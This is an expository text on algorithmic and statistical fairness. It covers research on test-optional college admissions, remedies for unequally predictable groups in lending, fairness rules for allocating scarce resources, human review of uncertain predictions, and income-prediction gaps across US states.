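*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) extends the hiring model to applicants with several signals, such as grades, recommendations and a test score. (This is a different Garg from the one who proposed refining scores.) In the model, skill has the same normal distribution among privileged students (group A) and disadvantaged students (group B). If B's recommendations are less flattering on average, a college that knows this can add the difference back, but it can't remove the random error in each signal.

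The college weights each signal in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its random error. Precisions add up, so each extra signal makes the college's estimate of skill more accurate. If skill has a variance of 1 and a group's signals have a total precision of P, they explain a share P/(1 + P) of the variance in skill. As in hiring, a group whose signals explain a smaller share gets fewer places when the college admits fewer than half its applicants.

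Some students can't take the test, perhaps because of the fee or the distance to a test centre, and so can't apply to a college that requires it. Garg, Li and Monachou cite Hyman's finding that for every ten poor students with college-ready scores on the SAT or ACT, another five would have scored as well but took neither test. That would mean two thirds of the qualified poor students had access.

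This example uses parameters from one of the paper's simulations. Groups A and B are the same size, and the college has places for 20% of all students. The test has a precision of 1 in both groups, while everything else in the application has a precision of 1 in A but only 0.2 in B. The test raises the share of variance in skill that the college can explain from 50% to 67% in A and from 17% to 55% in B. The table gives the results, with skill in standard deviations above the mean.

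| Policy | Share of A admitted | Share of B admitted | B's share of places | Average skill of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, all of B can take it | 21.2% | 18.8% | 47% | 1.09 |
| Test, two thirds of B can take it | 24.9% | 15.1% | 38% | 1.02 |
| Test, 40% of B can take it | 29.1% | 10.9% | 27% | 0.95 |
| No test | 26.3% | 13.7% | 34% | 0.80 |

If two thirds of group B can take the test, dropping the test lowers B's share of places, even though many more of B's members can then apply. If only 40% can take it, dropping the test raises B's share, but the college admits a less skilled class.

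The policy also changes which members of B get in. When two thirds of the group can take the test, a student in B whose skill is two standard deviations above the mean has an 86% chance of admission with access to the test and no chance without it. If the college drops the test, this student's chance is 38% regardless of access, compared with 87% for an equally skilled student in A.

### When dropping the test helps

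Garg, Li and Monachou prove that dropping the test raises B's share of places only if the proportion of B who can take it is below a threshold, which is 56% in the example. Average skill also has a threshold for each group, so dropping the test can raise the admitted class's average if it brings in enough good applicants. In the example, this would happen only if almost nobody in B could take the test.

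If everyone has access to the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group. The effect on B's share of places depends on how much of the variance in skill the college can explain in each group. B gains places if the ratio of A's explained share to B's falls when the test is dropped. In the example, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 3, so B loses places.

The opposite happens if the test is the weak signal for B. Suppose the rest of the application has a precision of 1 in both groups, while the test's precision is 1 in A and 0.2 in B. With full access, dropping the test raises B's share from 47% to 50% and lowers the average skill of the class from 1.09 to 0.99. But the college becomes worse at finding B's best students, so the student in B with a skill of 2 still loses slightly, with a 79% chance of admission instead of 81%.

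These results assume that the college considers each student's background. In one of the paper's simulations, dropping the test widened the gap in admission chances between equally skilled members of A and B when the college considered background. When the college ignored background, dropping the test narrowed the gap for highly skilled students.

### Applicants who decide whether to take the test

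The model so far has assumed that access to the test is random. But some students can take the test at a cost, and they will weigh that cost against their chance of admission. In this version, students take the test if the rest of their application is strong enough. The same number of students going without the test then does less harm than under random access, because most of them would have been rejected anyway.

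Now suppose there are two colleges, and every student prefers the first, which requires the test, to the second, which doesn't. Some students who are sure of a place at the second college won't take the test, while some weaker students will take it because the first college is their only chance of admission. The first college can therefore end up with less skilled students than the second.

Each college's best policy may also depend on what the other does. In one simulation with an expensive test, the preferred college would get its strongest class if both colleges required the test. But the other college would then gain by dropping the requirement, and the preferred college would do better to drop it too. With a cheap test, both colleges keep the requirement.

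### A simulation with Texas data

Garg, Li and Monachou estimated the precision of real signals from records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They grouped the students by how economically privileged their high schools were and measured skill by grades after the first year of college. The table gives the standard deviation of each signal's error, in grade points.

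| | High school class rank | Test score | First-year college grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| More privileged schools (A) | 2.00 | 3.30 | 0.98 |
| Less privileged schools (B) | 2.65 | 3.11 | 0.91 |

The test is less precise than class rank in both groups, but adding it to class rank raises total precision by 73% in group B, compared with 37% in group A.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 applicants, half from each group, competing for 1,000 places. Everyone in group A could take the test, but only 40% of group B could. They based this gap on figures from California, where students from the poorest two fifths of families are 38% as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two fifths.

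| Other signal | Who in B takes the test | Average grade, with test | Average grade, no test | B's share, with test | B's share, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| Class rank | The 40% with the best prospects | 3.42 | 3.33 | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| First-year grades | A random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29.4% | 52.4% |
| First-year grades | The 40% with the best prospects | 3.76 | 3.74 | 52.5% | 52.4% |

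Dropping the test improves both outcomes only when the college has a very good substitute and the barrier to taking the test is unrelated to skill. First-year college grades would be good enough, but they don't exist yet when a college is choosing among school leavers. If the college has only class rank, the effect on B's share depends on why people skip the test.

Real students probably fall between the two assumptions. Over 99.9% of the applicants in the data had test scores, so the researchers had to invent the barriers. They could also use only students who had enrolled. They describe the results as suggestive examples and don't recommend a policy for any particular college.

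### Withheld scores at Dartmouth

Most colleges that dropped the requirement became test-optional, letting applicants choose whether to send a score. This removes the barrier and can preserve the information, provided applicants send scores when it would help them. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) examined applications to 50 major colleges for entry in 2021 and found that applicants tended to disclose high scores and withhold low ones. However, applicants can only guess what score a college regards as high.

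Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024) found in *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* that many disadvantaged applicants to Dartmouth College guessed wrong about whether to submit their scores. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) analyse this more fully in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*. They compared about 42,000 applicants from two years when Dartmouth required a score with 57,000 from two test-optional years. They counted applicants as less advantaged if they were in the first generation of a US family to attend college, lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income, or went to a high school among the 20% in the US facing the most hardship.

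Dartmouth judges a test score against the applicant's circumstances. When it required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants with scores of 1400 to 1440 (out of 1600) and 3.8% of other applicants with the same scores. But the published figures showed only that three quarters of its students had scored at least 1440. In the test-optional years, about half of the applicants in this range withheld their scores, whatever their background.

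The researchers could see some of these withheld scores. Of the 26,000 applicants who didn't want their scores considered, about 5,000 had already sent them. The admissions office ignored these scores, but they stayed on file. Among less advantaged applicants with scores of at least 1420, Dartmouth admitted 10.2% of those who let it consider their scores and 2.9% of those who didn't. For first-generation applicants, the rates were 10.0% and 4.3%. Cascio and colleagues estimate that each year about 1,000 less advantaged applicants withheld scores above 1400.

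The difference is just as large within the narrow range from 1450 to 1490, where the admission rates were 7.4% for applicants who sent their scores and 2.0% for those who withheld them, so it probably doesn't arise just because those who sent scores had higher ones. Applicants who withheld scores may also have had weaker applications in other ways, which the comparison doesn't adjust for. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because there was little difference among more advantaged applicants in the same range. The benefit of sending a high score was also larger for applicants from high schools that had sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications in the four years. This fits the model, because the college knows less about what grades from those schools mean.

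Disadvantaged applicants with low scores gained from the policy, because withholding their scores slightly improved their chance of admission. Sacerdote and colleagues think these applicants took some of the places that high scorers lost. However, the policy doesn't seem to have attracted a more disadvantaged pool. Applications rose by 35%, but the first-generation share fell from 16% to 14%.

### Evidence from other colleges

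In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied 14,620 students at several of the most selective US colleges. Among students of similar background with the same high school grades, an extra 100 points on the SAT predicted first-year college grades about 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale. A high school average of 4.0 rather than 3.2 predicted college grades less than 0.1 points higher. Students admitted without a score did about as well as those who scored 1300.

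High school grades may do little to help these colleges distinguish between applicants, because so many applicants have nearly perfect grades. The evidence for less selective colleges is mixed. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Chicago's public schools in which high school grades predicted college graduation much better than ACT scores did. A college loses less information by dropping the test if its applicants' grades predict their outcomes well.

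The best evidence for test-optional policies comes from enrolment. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025), in *Test-Optional College Admissions*, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores after tests became optional, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. This is compatible with the Dartmouth findings, since a policy can help disadvantaged students with low scores while hurting those with high ones. But the gain didn't come from removing a barrier to applying, because the study found that application rates to the most selective colleges fell among the students the policy was meant to attract, according to The EDU Ledger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges*.

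Results elsewhere are more favourable. Gigafact (2024) cites research in which test-optional policies increased diversity at about 100 private universities. It also cites Zachary Bleemer's work on a University of California programme that admitted more disadvantaged students by accepting applicants with high grades despite low SAT scores. Test requirements appear to be a barrier in graduate admissions too. Garg, Li and Monachou report that after Berkeley dropped its graduate admissions test, doctoral applications from underrepresented minorities rose by 42%, while graduate applications overall rose by 19%.

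The most selective colleges have nevertheless gone back to requiring tests. MIT did so in 2022, and Dartmouth announced in 2024, soon after its study, that it would do the same. Yale followed in May 2026. In June, Columbia became the last of the eight Ivy League universities to announce that it would require scores again, starting with students who apply in 2027–28 (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*). Notre Dame announced in September 2026 that it will require scores for entry in 2028.

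The University of California, which ignores test scores altogether, is reconsidering its policy. More than 3,000 of its science and engineering faculty signed a letter asking it to do so, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC’s consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026).

Colleges could also keep the test requirement while making the test easier to take. Some states pay for all public school students to take the SAT or ACT and offer it at more convenient times. In the example above, giving everyone in group B access to the test, instead of two thirds of them, would raise the group's share of places from 38% to 47% and also improve the admitted class.

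### A test that predicts less well for poorer students

One objection is that the test may be a worse guide to poorer students' ability. Escudé and colleagues state this as fact, citing Rothstein's *College performance predictions and the SAT* (2004), but his main results are about something else. Using University of California data, Rothstein found that the SAT contributes about 20% less to predictions of first-year grades than the usual methods imply, and that much of its predictive power comes from its correlation with the demographics of students' high schools. A high score is partly a sign that a student went to a privileged school, which doesn't help a college choose among students from the same school.

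Data from the most selective colleges partly support Rothstein. When Friedman and colleagues controlled for students' backgrounds, the grade difference associated with 100 SAT points fell from 0.17 to 0.11. But it was still 0.10 among students from the same high school, so the score also predicts differences in grades between students with similar schooling.

Disadvantaged students earned the same college grades as other students with equal scores, or slightly lower ones, so the scores didn't underestimate them. But the data somewhat support the claim that the test is less informative about poorer students. An extra 100 points predicted grades 0.08 higher for first-generation students and 0.11 higher for others. At Dartmouth, SAT scores explained 14% of the variation in first-year grades among less advantaged students and 20% among the rest.

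In the Texas data, however, the test was slightly more precise for group B, and a University of California task force concluded in 2020 that scores predicted better for underrepresented groups. All these comparisons use only enrolled students, which can distort the results in the same way as studying only approved borrowers.

Even if the test is noisier for poorer students, it may still be the best signal a college has about them. Suppose in the first example the test is half as precise for B as for A. It is still two and a half times as precise as the rest of B's application. If everyone can take the test, B gets 43% of the places with it and 34% without it. The variance of the test's error would have to be nearly twelve times as large for B as for A before B got more places without the test.

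A college deciding whether to keep the test therefore has to compare it with the other information it has about the same students. At Dartmouth, that other information did not help high scorers stand out among less advantaged applicants who withheld their scores. The college admitted 2.9% of those with scores of at least 1420 and 4.4% of those with lower scores.

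## Loan applicants in a US household survey: lower cutoffs or more data

If a lender's scores fail to identify many of a group's good borrowers, the lender can lower the cutoff for that group or collect more data on its members. Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, compares these remedies in a simulation based on a US household survey. Most lending examples so far used groups with the same true risks, but Reich's groups have different average outcomes. Reich shows that good borrowers in the group with the lower average can be rejected more often than those in the other group, even when the lender has equally good information about both.

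### Equal information and unequal chances

Reich's model is like Aigner and Cain's model of hiring, except that the lender never sees which group an applicant belongs to. The lender estimates ability to repay from financial data such as income and savings, and these data also account for the difference between the groups' averages. As in the hiring model, an applicant's estimate is on average w times their true ability plus (1 − w) times their group's average, where w is the share of the variance in ability that the data explain.

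If w is the same in both groups, equally able applicants from the two groups get estimates that differ on average by 1 − w times the difference between the group averages. Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't remove this gap, because other data can reflect the same difference. For instance, a reliable borrower from the poorer group is more likely to have low savings, and the lender can't see what makes that person reliable despite them.

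In Reich's example, average ability is 0 in one group and −1 in the other. Ability has a variance of 2 in both groups, and the data explain half of it. Applicants are qualified if their ability is above 0, which is true of 50% of the higher-average group and 24% of the lower-average group. The true positive rates for these groups are 29% and 9% with a strict cutoff of 1 for estimated ability, and 97% and 88% with a lenient cutoff of −1.

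Real credit files probably explain only part of the difference between groups, since Bakker and colleagues found different default rates for Black and white people with the same score. In that case, the lower-average group's estimates are too high on average, and its good borrowers lose less.

### Two ways to close the gap

Reich also proves a theorem that applies however the lender makes its decisions, as long as it makes some mistakes. Suppose a smaller share of one group is qualified. Its true positive rate can match or exceed the other group's only if at least one of these conditions holds:

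- the group makes up a larger share of the people selected than of the people qualified;
- its PPV (the share of selected people who are qualified) is at least as high as the other group's, and its NPV (the share of rejected people who are unqualified) is higher.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. With s for the share of a group that the lender selects and b for its base rate, the rule gives

true positive rate = PPV × s/b,

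1 − true positive rate = (1 − NPV) × (1 − s)/b.

If the first condition fails, s/b is no higher in the lower-average group than in the other group. A lower PPV would then give the lower-average group a lower true positive rate, by the first equation. Its selection rate s must also be lower, because its b is lower, so (1 − s)/b is higher. By the second equation, the lender then misses a larger share of that group's qualified members unless the group's NPV is higher.

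Meeting one of the conditions may not be enough. At the lenient cutoff in the example, with groups of equal size, the lower-average group makes up 32% of qualified applicants and 37% of those accepted, but its true positive rate is nine percentage points lower than the other group's.

Each condition corresponds to one of the two remedies. The table compares the remedies at the strict cutoff, assuming that better data would explain 80% of the variance in the lower-average group.

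| | Share of group accepted | Share of those accepted who are qualified | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-average group | 15.9% | 92% | 29% |
| Lower-average group, same cutoff | 2.3% | 90% | 9% |
| Lower-average group, cutoff of 0.33 | 9.1% | 77% | 29% |
| Lower-average group, better data | 5.7% | 98% | 23% |

Lowering the cutoff closes the gap completely, but nearly a quarter of the group's extra loans go to unqualified people. With better data, most of the gap closes and almost everyone the lender accepts is qualified. At the lenient cutoff, better data would raise the group's true positive rate from 88% to 98%.

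### The simulation

Reich uses data from the Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation. She counts adults as creditworthy if they paid their rent or mortgage and their utility bills in every month of 2014. A logistic regression predicts this from total assets, total debt and monthly income. About 55% of the adults had studied beyond high school, and the rest form the less-educated group. The model doesn't use education, but at every cutoff it accepts a smaller share of the creditworthy people in the less-educated group. It also accepts a smaller share of that group's defaulters.

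The simulated lender's profit is the number of good loans minus k times the number of bad ones, so it wants to lend whenever the chance of repayment is above k/(1 + k). Reich compares three schemes over a range of values for k:

- one cutoff for everyone, chosen to maximise profit;
- a separate cutoff for each group, chosen so that the true positive rates are equal;
- one cutoff, with new scores for the less-educated group that also use detailed household finances, food security, family structure and participation in social programmes.

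The table shows how the second and third schemes differ from the first.

| | Group cutoffs | More data on the less-educated group |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, less-educated | Higher | Higher, and above the group-cutoff rate except at the lowest k |
| True positive rate, more-educated | Lower | About the same |
| Profit, before paying for data | Lower at many values of k | Higher at every k |
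| Good loans | Usually fewer | More |
| Bad loans | About the same | About the same |

Group cutoffs equalize the rates by raising the less-educated group's rate and lowering the other group's. Accepting more applicants from the less-educated group means lending to riskier people, so the lender limits the cost by also turning away some creditworthy people in the other group. With the original scores, creditworthy and defaulting members of the less-educated group are bunched together at low values. The extra data separates them, so the lender can find more good borrowers without making more bad loans. Profit also rises, as we would expect from the refinement theorem, since a lender can always ignore new information.

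However, this comparison favours collecting more data. The lender gets the extra facts for free, and the group cutoffs are set without them, although a lender could combine the two remedies. A real lender would also want the extra facts about its more-educated applicants, which could reopen the gap. And paying household bills is only a rough guide to whether someone would repay a loan.

### What the extra data costs

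Reich notes that paying for data would reduce the profits in the simulation. The milder lending example from earlier shows roughly how much a lender could afford to spend. In that example, a repaid loan earned $1, a default cost $3, and the cutoff was 0.75. A lender that knew everyone's true risk earned $5 from the 100 members of group B, while a lender without that knowledge made no loans to them. The data was therefore worth 5 cents per applicant, or 5% of the profit on a repaid loan. A lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan could spend up to $50 on each applicant, but one that makes small loans might not be able to afford even a phone call to each.

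Extra data may also help less when cutoffs are well below the average, as Reich found at the lowest values of k. Most creditworthy people already get loans at such cutoffs, so extra data can identify fewer new ones.

In the simulation, the lender asks only less-educated people whether they have enough to eat and who lives with them. They might reasonably resent having to reveal more than others to get the same loan, and those who admit to going hungry may be refused because of it. Some of the questions could also be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance, so a US lender probably couldn't lower applicants' scores for taking part in a social programme.

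Reich proposes "Affirmative Information" as an alternative to affirmative action, which the US Supreme Court has struck down in college admissions. But in lending, separate scores for each group, as in the simulation, may be no easier to defend than separate cutoffs. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) says that people commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out different models for different protected groups. A lender could avoid this problem by requesting extra records from anyone with little credit history, whatever their group.

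Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, want US lending law to cover how accurately lenders predict repayment in each group. They argue that the law's traditional focus on approval rates and interest rates has discouraged lenders from using new data and machine learning. If regulators also checked accuracy, lenders would have a reason to buy data that improves accuracy for the less predictable group, even where it adds little to profit.

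### A better model, more people or more features

"More data" can mean records on more people or more facts about each person, and a lender could waste a lot of money on the wrong kind. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to choose. They split a model's average error in a group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain set of features repay. The best prediction for them is 0.7, and its average squared error, the noise, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that a lender trains its model on many samples, and the predictions for these people average 0.6. The bias is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. If the predictions vary between samples with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04, and the total error is 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.26.

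Bias, variance and noise have different remedies. A large bias in one group means the model is too simple to fit that group, so the lender needs a better model. A large variance usually means the lender trained the model on too few members of the group and should add more. Noise comes from chance and from everything the features leave out, so only new features can reduce it. If noise differs between groups, a lender without new features can make their errors equal only by predicting one group less accurately than it could.

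The lender can estimate variance by training the model on repeated subsamples. Noise and bias are harder to separate, but noise is the same for every model that uses the same features, so switching models can reveal differences in bias. The lender can also plot each group's error against the number of people in the training data, n. Chen and colleagues find that the curve usually follows

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

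where α, β and δ are constants estimated from the data. More people can reduce the first term but not δ, so the fitted curve predicts how much of a gap would remain with unlimited records.

Chen and colleagues used census data from 32,561 people to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Their model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between these rates by 40%, but they estimated from fitted curves that a gap of about four percentage points would remain however many people they added. Among managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and only 16% of the high-earning men, a much larger gap than in other jobs. They suggest adding a feature that divides managers into more specific job categories.

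The second test predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model wasn't most accurate for them, so the number of records can't be the whole explanation. The model's error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, even though the two groups died at similar rates. Chance may have exaggerated the range because some groups were small. Only about 570 patients were Asian, and far fewer of those had cancer.

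In a third test, on book reviews, the researchers predicted ratings less accurately for female authors than for male ones. They estimate that adding reviews of women's books could remove the gap. For mortgages, however, Blattner and Nelson found that separate models and equal weighting barely changed the accuracy gap, so lenders would probably do better to look for new features than to collect more files of the same kind.

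#### Dividing a sampling budget

If the lender needs data on more people, it has to decide how many to add from each group. Fallah and colleagues study this choice for a lender that must use the same linear model for everyone and has chosen how much weight to give each group's errors. In their setting, the best numbers depend on what the lender already knows.

Many lenders know the characteristics of all their applicants but have repayment records for only a few. They should collect more records from the group where prediction errors matter more to them, outcomes are noisier or characteristics vary more. For example, suppose groups A and B matter equally and differ only in the standard deviation of the noise, which is twice as large in B. A lender with a budget for 900 records should then collect 600 from B and 300 from A. This resembles a rule for surveys that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934.

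If the lender doesn't know how characteristics are distributed in each group, it must also estimate this from the sample. A mistake about either group then shifts the shared model towards the wrong compromise between them. Such mistakes matter more when the groups differ more in what predicts default, and when they differ greatly, the lender should sample similar numbers of people from each. These rules are for the worst case in a simplified model. They also address only the error that comes from having too few people, so they can't help when the features carry little information about group B.

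### The case for different cutoffs

A lender can change a cutoff immediately, without buying records or asking personal questions. Changing cutoffs may also be the only remedy if a group's outcomes depend more on chance, because more data would not help. But the results depend on what the new cutoffs are meant to equalise and on how informative the scores are for each group.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) considers cases where the number of places is fixed, such as appointments with a specialist. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in each group have a disease. In group A, the clinic can use its score to identify 100 patients who each have a 90% chance of having the disease. In group B, every patient has a score of 10%.

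| Rule | Appointments, A | Appointments, B | Cases found, A | Cases found, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most cases | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Equal true positive rates | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

To equalize true positive rates, the clinic must give most of its appointments to the group it knows least about, because it needs nine appointments in B to match one in A. It then finds 18 cases instead of 90. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this kind of loss has no limit. If the disease were rarer and the clinic still knew nothing about B, nearly every appointment would go to a healthy person.

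Two suggested rules limit the loss in total cases found. Proportional fairness, for groups of equal size, maximises the product of the numbers of cases found in each group. With two such groups, the clinic always finds at least half as many cases as it could without any rule. Achievable equal opportunity counts only the cases that the clinic could find in a group by giving that group every appointment. The clinic could find 90 such cases in A and 10 in B, so dividing the appointments equally finds half of each. With m groups, the clinic finds at least 1/m of the maximum under this rule. Under both rules, the clinic finds only 5 of the 100 cases in B. To do much better there without abandoning A's members, it would have to learn more about B's.

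#### Making decisions mean the same in both groups

Another possible aim is for accepted applicants to be equally likely to repay whatever their group, and likewise for refused applicants. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use US credit scores to predict who will repay. When they choose the decisions most often correct, 91% of accepted white applicants repay, compared with 79% of accepted Black applicants. Among those refused, 20% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants would have repaid.

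Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that finds the most accurate decisions for which the percentage of accepted borrowers who would repay is equal across groups, and so is the percentage of refused borrowers who would repay. In this example, those percentages are 91% and 23%, and the share of correct decisions falls only from 88.2% to 86.8%. The algorithm needs a different rule for each group and has to decide some cases at random. White borrowers' scores allow more accurate decisions than Black borrowers' scores do, so the algorithm adds randomness to the decisions about white borrowers until both percentages match across the groups.

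But this makes it harder for Black borrowers to get loans. If r is the share of refused borrowers who would have repaid, the selection rate s is (b − r)/(PPV − r). With these percentages, the share of Black borrowers accepted falls by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points and the share of white borrowers by at most about 4, whatever the base rate b. Reich's theorem shows that the true positive rates can't be equal here either. When PPV and NPV are the same in both groups, s/b is lower for the lower-average group, so neither of her conditions holds. A lender that wants to accept more good borrowers from that group should therefore choose its cutoffs with a different aim.

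### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A lender could instead keep its scores and cutoffs and have a loan officer review the uncertain cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In selective abstention, the officer decides without seeing the model's prediction. In selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

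Both start from a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a predicted chance p, the paper uses the entropy

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The lender refers every case with an entropy above some threshold. In the extreme lending example, where everyone in A scores 0 or 1 and everyone in B scores 0.5, it would refer all of B and none of A. Real lenders have a milder version of the same problem. Sargeant and colleagues argue that people with noisy or incomplete credit histories get more uncertain predictions, so they wait longer for a decision and depend more on which officer they happen to get.

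Entropy doesn't always pick out the less predictable group, because it measures how close a prediction is to 0.5, which can be very different from how much more a lender could learn from a better score. In the milder example, A's scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have entropies of 0.72, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.72, while B's scores of 0.3 and 0.7 both have an entropy of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.8, the lender refers half of A and all of B, but with a threshold of 0.9, it refers half of A and nobody in B. Similarly, if a hospital gives everyone in a group a 1% risk of cancer, the entropy is only 0.08, so no doctor reviews these patients, even though the score doesn't distinguish those in danger from the rest.

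#### Whether the reviewer helps

Review by a loan officer is most likely to help if the officer finds something that isn't in the file, for example by asking about a missed payment. Without new facts, the officer's opinion may be just as uncertain as the model's prediction.

Sargeant and colleagues cite discouraging evidence on human judgement from Angelova and colleagues, who studied judges setting bail with the help of an algorithm. Most of the judges who overrode it did no better than chance, although a small minority beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Nobody has a reliable way to identify such people in advance. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about loan officers who see a flag on a favourable prediction and refuse the loan. If officers do this more often to people from one group, the flags will harm the applicants they were meant to protect.

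They still prefer flagging an uncertain prediction to withholding it, mainly for legal reasons. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sending more of a group's members into a slower, less consistent process could count as such a disadvantage. The lender would then have to explain why it didn't use a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating its scores or showing the officer a flag. The case against the lender would be stronger if the uncertainty came from poor calibration it could have fixed.

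UK data protection law may encourage superficial reviews. If no human was meaningfully involved in a decision, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people the right to an explanation and the right to contest it. A firm may therefore avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. Sargeant and colleagues suggest that firms record each prediction's entropy, whether it triggered a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Their examples are hypothetical, and they call for research on whether flags lead reviewers to override predictions more often for some groups than for others.

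## Income prediction in fifty US states, and what a harder-to-predict group is owed

Even after trying better data, different cutoffs and human review, a lender will usually predict some groups better than others. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, examined how common such differences are by predicting incomes instead of loan repayment. Their data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and covered full-time workers in all 50 US states. They divided the workers by sex and, separately, into white and non-white. For each state and division, they fitted models using one feature at a time (age, education, marital status, or whether the worker was the householder), which gave 400 combinations of state, division and feature.

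For each combination, they calculated how much the feature could reduce prediction error in each group, compared with predicting the same average income for everyone. The gap ratio compares the two reductions:

gap ratio = reduction for men / reduction for women.

For the other split, the ratio is the reduction for white workers divided by the reduction for non-white workers. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally useful in both groups.

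The median gap ratio was 0.80, and the ratios ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of the combinations. In 26%, the feature was more than twice as useful in one group as in the other. The last column of the table shows the number of states where this happened.

| Division | Feature | Lowest ratio | Median | Highest ratio | States with more than a twofold difference |
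|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | Age | 0.58 | 1.32 | 2.02 | 1 |
| Men / women | Education | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 2 |
| Men / women | Marital status | 0.71 | 1.62 | 2.18 | 7 |
| Men / women | Householder | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.81 | 3 |
| White / non-white | Age | 0.10 | 0.61 | 3.48 | 17 |
| White / non-white | Education | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 6 |
| White / non-white | Marital status | 0.18 | 0.53 | 2.96 | 25 |
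| White / non-white | Householder | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.85 | 43 |

No group is always harder to predict. In North Dakota, age is about ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white workers, but in Hawaii it is about three and a half times more predictive for white workers. Marital status is usually more predictive of men's incomes than women's, which fits earlier research linking marriage to higher pay mainly for men.

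Unequal predictability therefore seems to be common when a model relies on one feature. With more features, the differences can shrink. Han and colleagues fitted models with all four features in three states chosen for their large differences. In California, the ratio was 1.22 for men and women and 1.14 for white and non-white workers. It was still 1.71 for race in Hawaii, and in North Dakota it was 0.53 for sex and 0.32 for race.

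The North Dakota figure for age may also exaggerate how much age matters. The baseline is the average income of all the state's workers, who are mostly white. If non-white workers earn less on average, a model fitted to them improves on that baseline by using their own average, even if age doesn't help. North Dakota also has few non-white workers, so chance could have changed the ratio considerably.

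### Four aims for a shared model

These differences matter most when one model has to serve both groups, because improving it for one group can make it worse for the other. Suppose a firm predicts income from age in groups A and B, which are the same size. Incomes, in units of $10,000, have the same average and a variance of 10 in both groups. Each standard deviation of age adds 3 units to expected income in A but only 1 in B, so age accounts for 90% of the variance in A and 10% in B. If the firm adds c units for each standard deviation of age, whatever a person's group, the average squared errors are

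error in A = 1 + (3 − c)²,

error in B = 9 + (1 − c)².

With c = 0, the firm ignores age and its error is 10 in both A and B. The lowest error it could achieve is 1 in A and 9 in B, so it could reduce the error by at most 9 in A and 1 in B. The table shows the best value of c for four aims.

| Aim | c | Error in A | Error in B | Share of achievable improvement, A | Share of achievable improvement, B |
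|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | 2 | 2 | 10 | 89% | 0% |
| Equal share of achievable improvement | 1.5 | 3.25 | 9.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Lowest error for the worst-off group | 1 | 5 | 9 | 56% | 100% |
| Equal error | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

If the firm minimises total error, the model does not improve predictions for B. Protecting the worst-off group gives B the most accurate predictions possible, but it raises A's error from 2 to 5 while reducing B's from 10 to 9. The firm can equalise the errors only by discarding the information about age, which leaves both groups worse off than protecting the worst-off group does.

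Han and colleagues favour equal shares. They treat the groups as players bargaining over a shared model, who get the average prediction if they fail to agree. For two groups, equal shares is the solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for bargaining problems in 1975. It never leaves a group worse off than it would be with no model, and it doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each group's errors. The second property is useful because a one-point reduction in error may be easy in one group and impossible in another.

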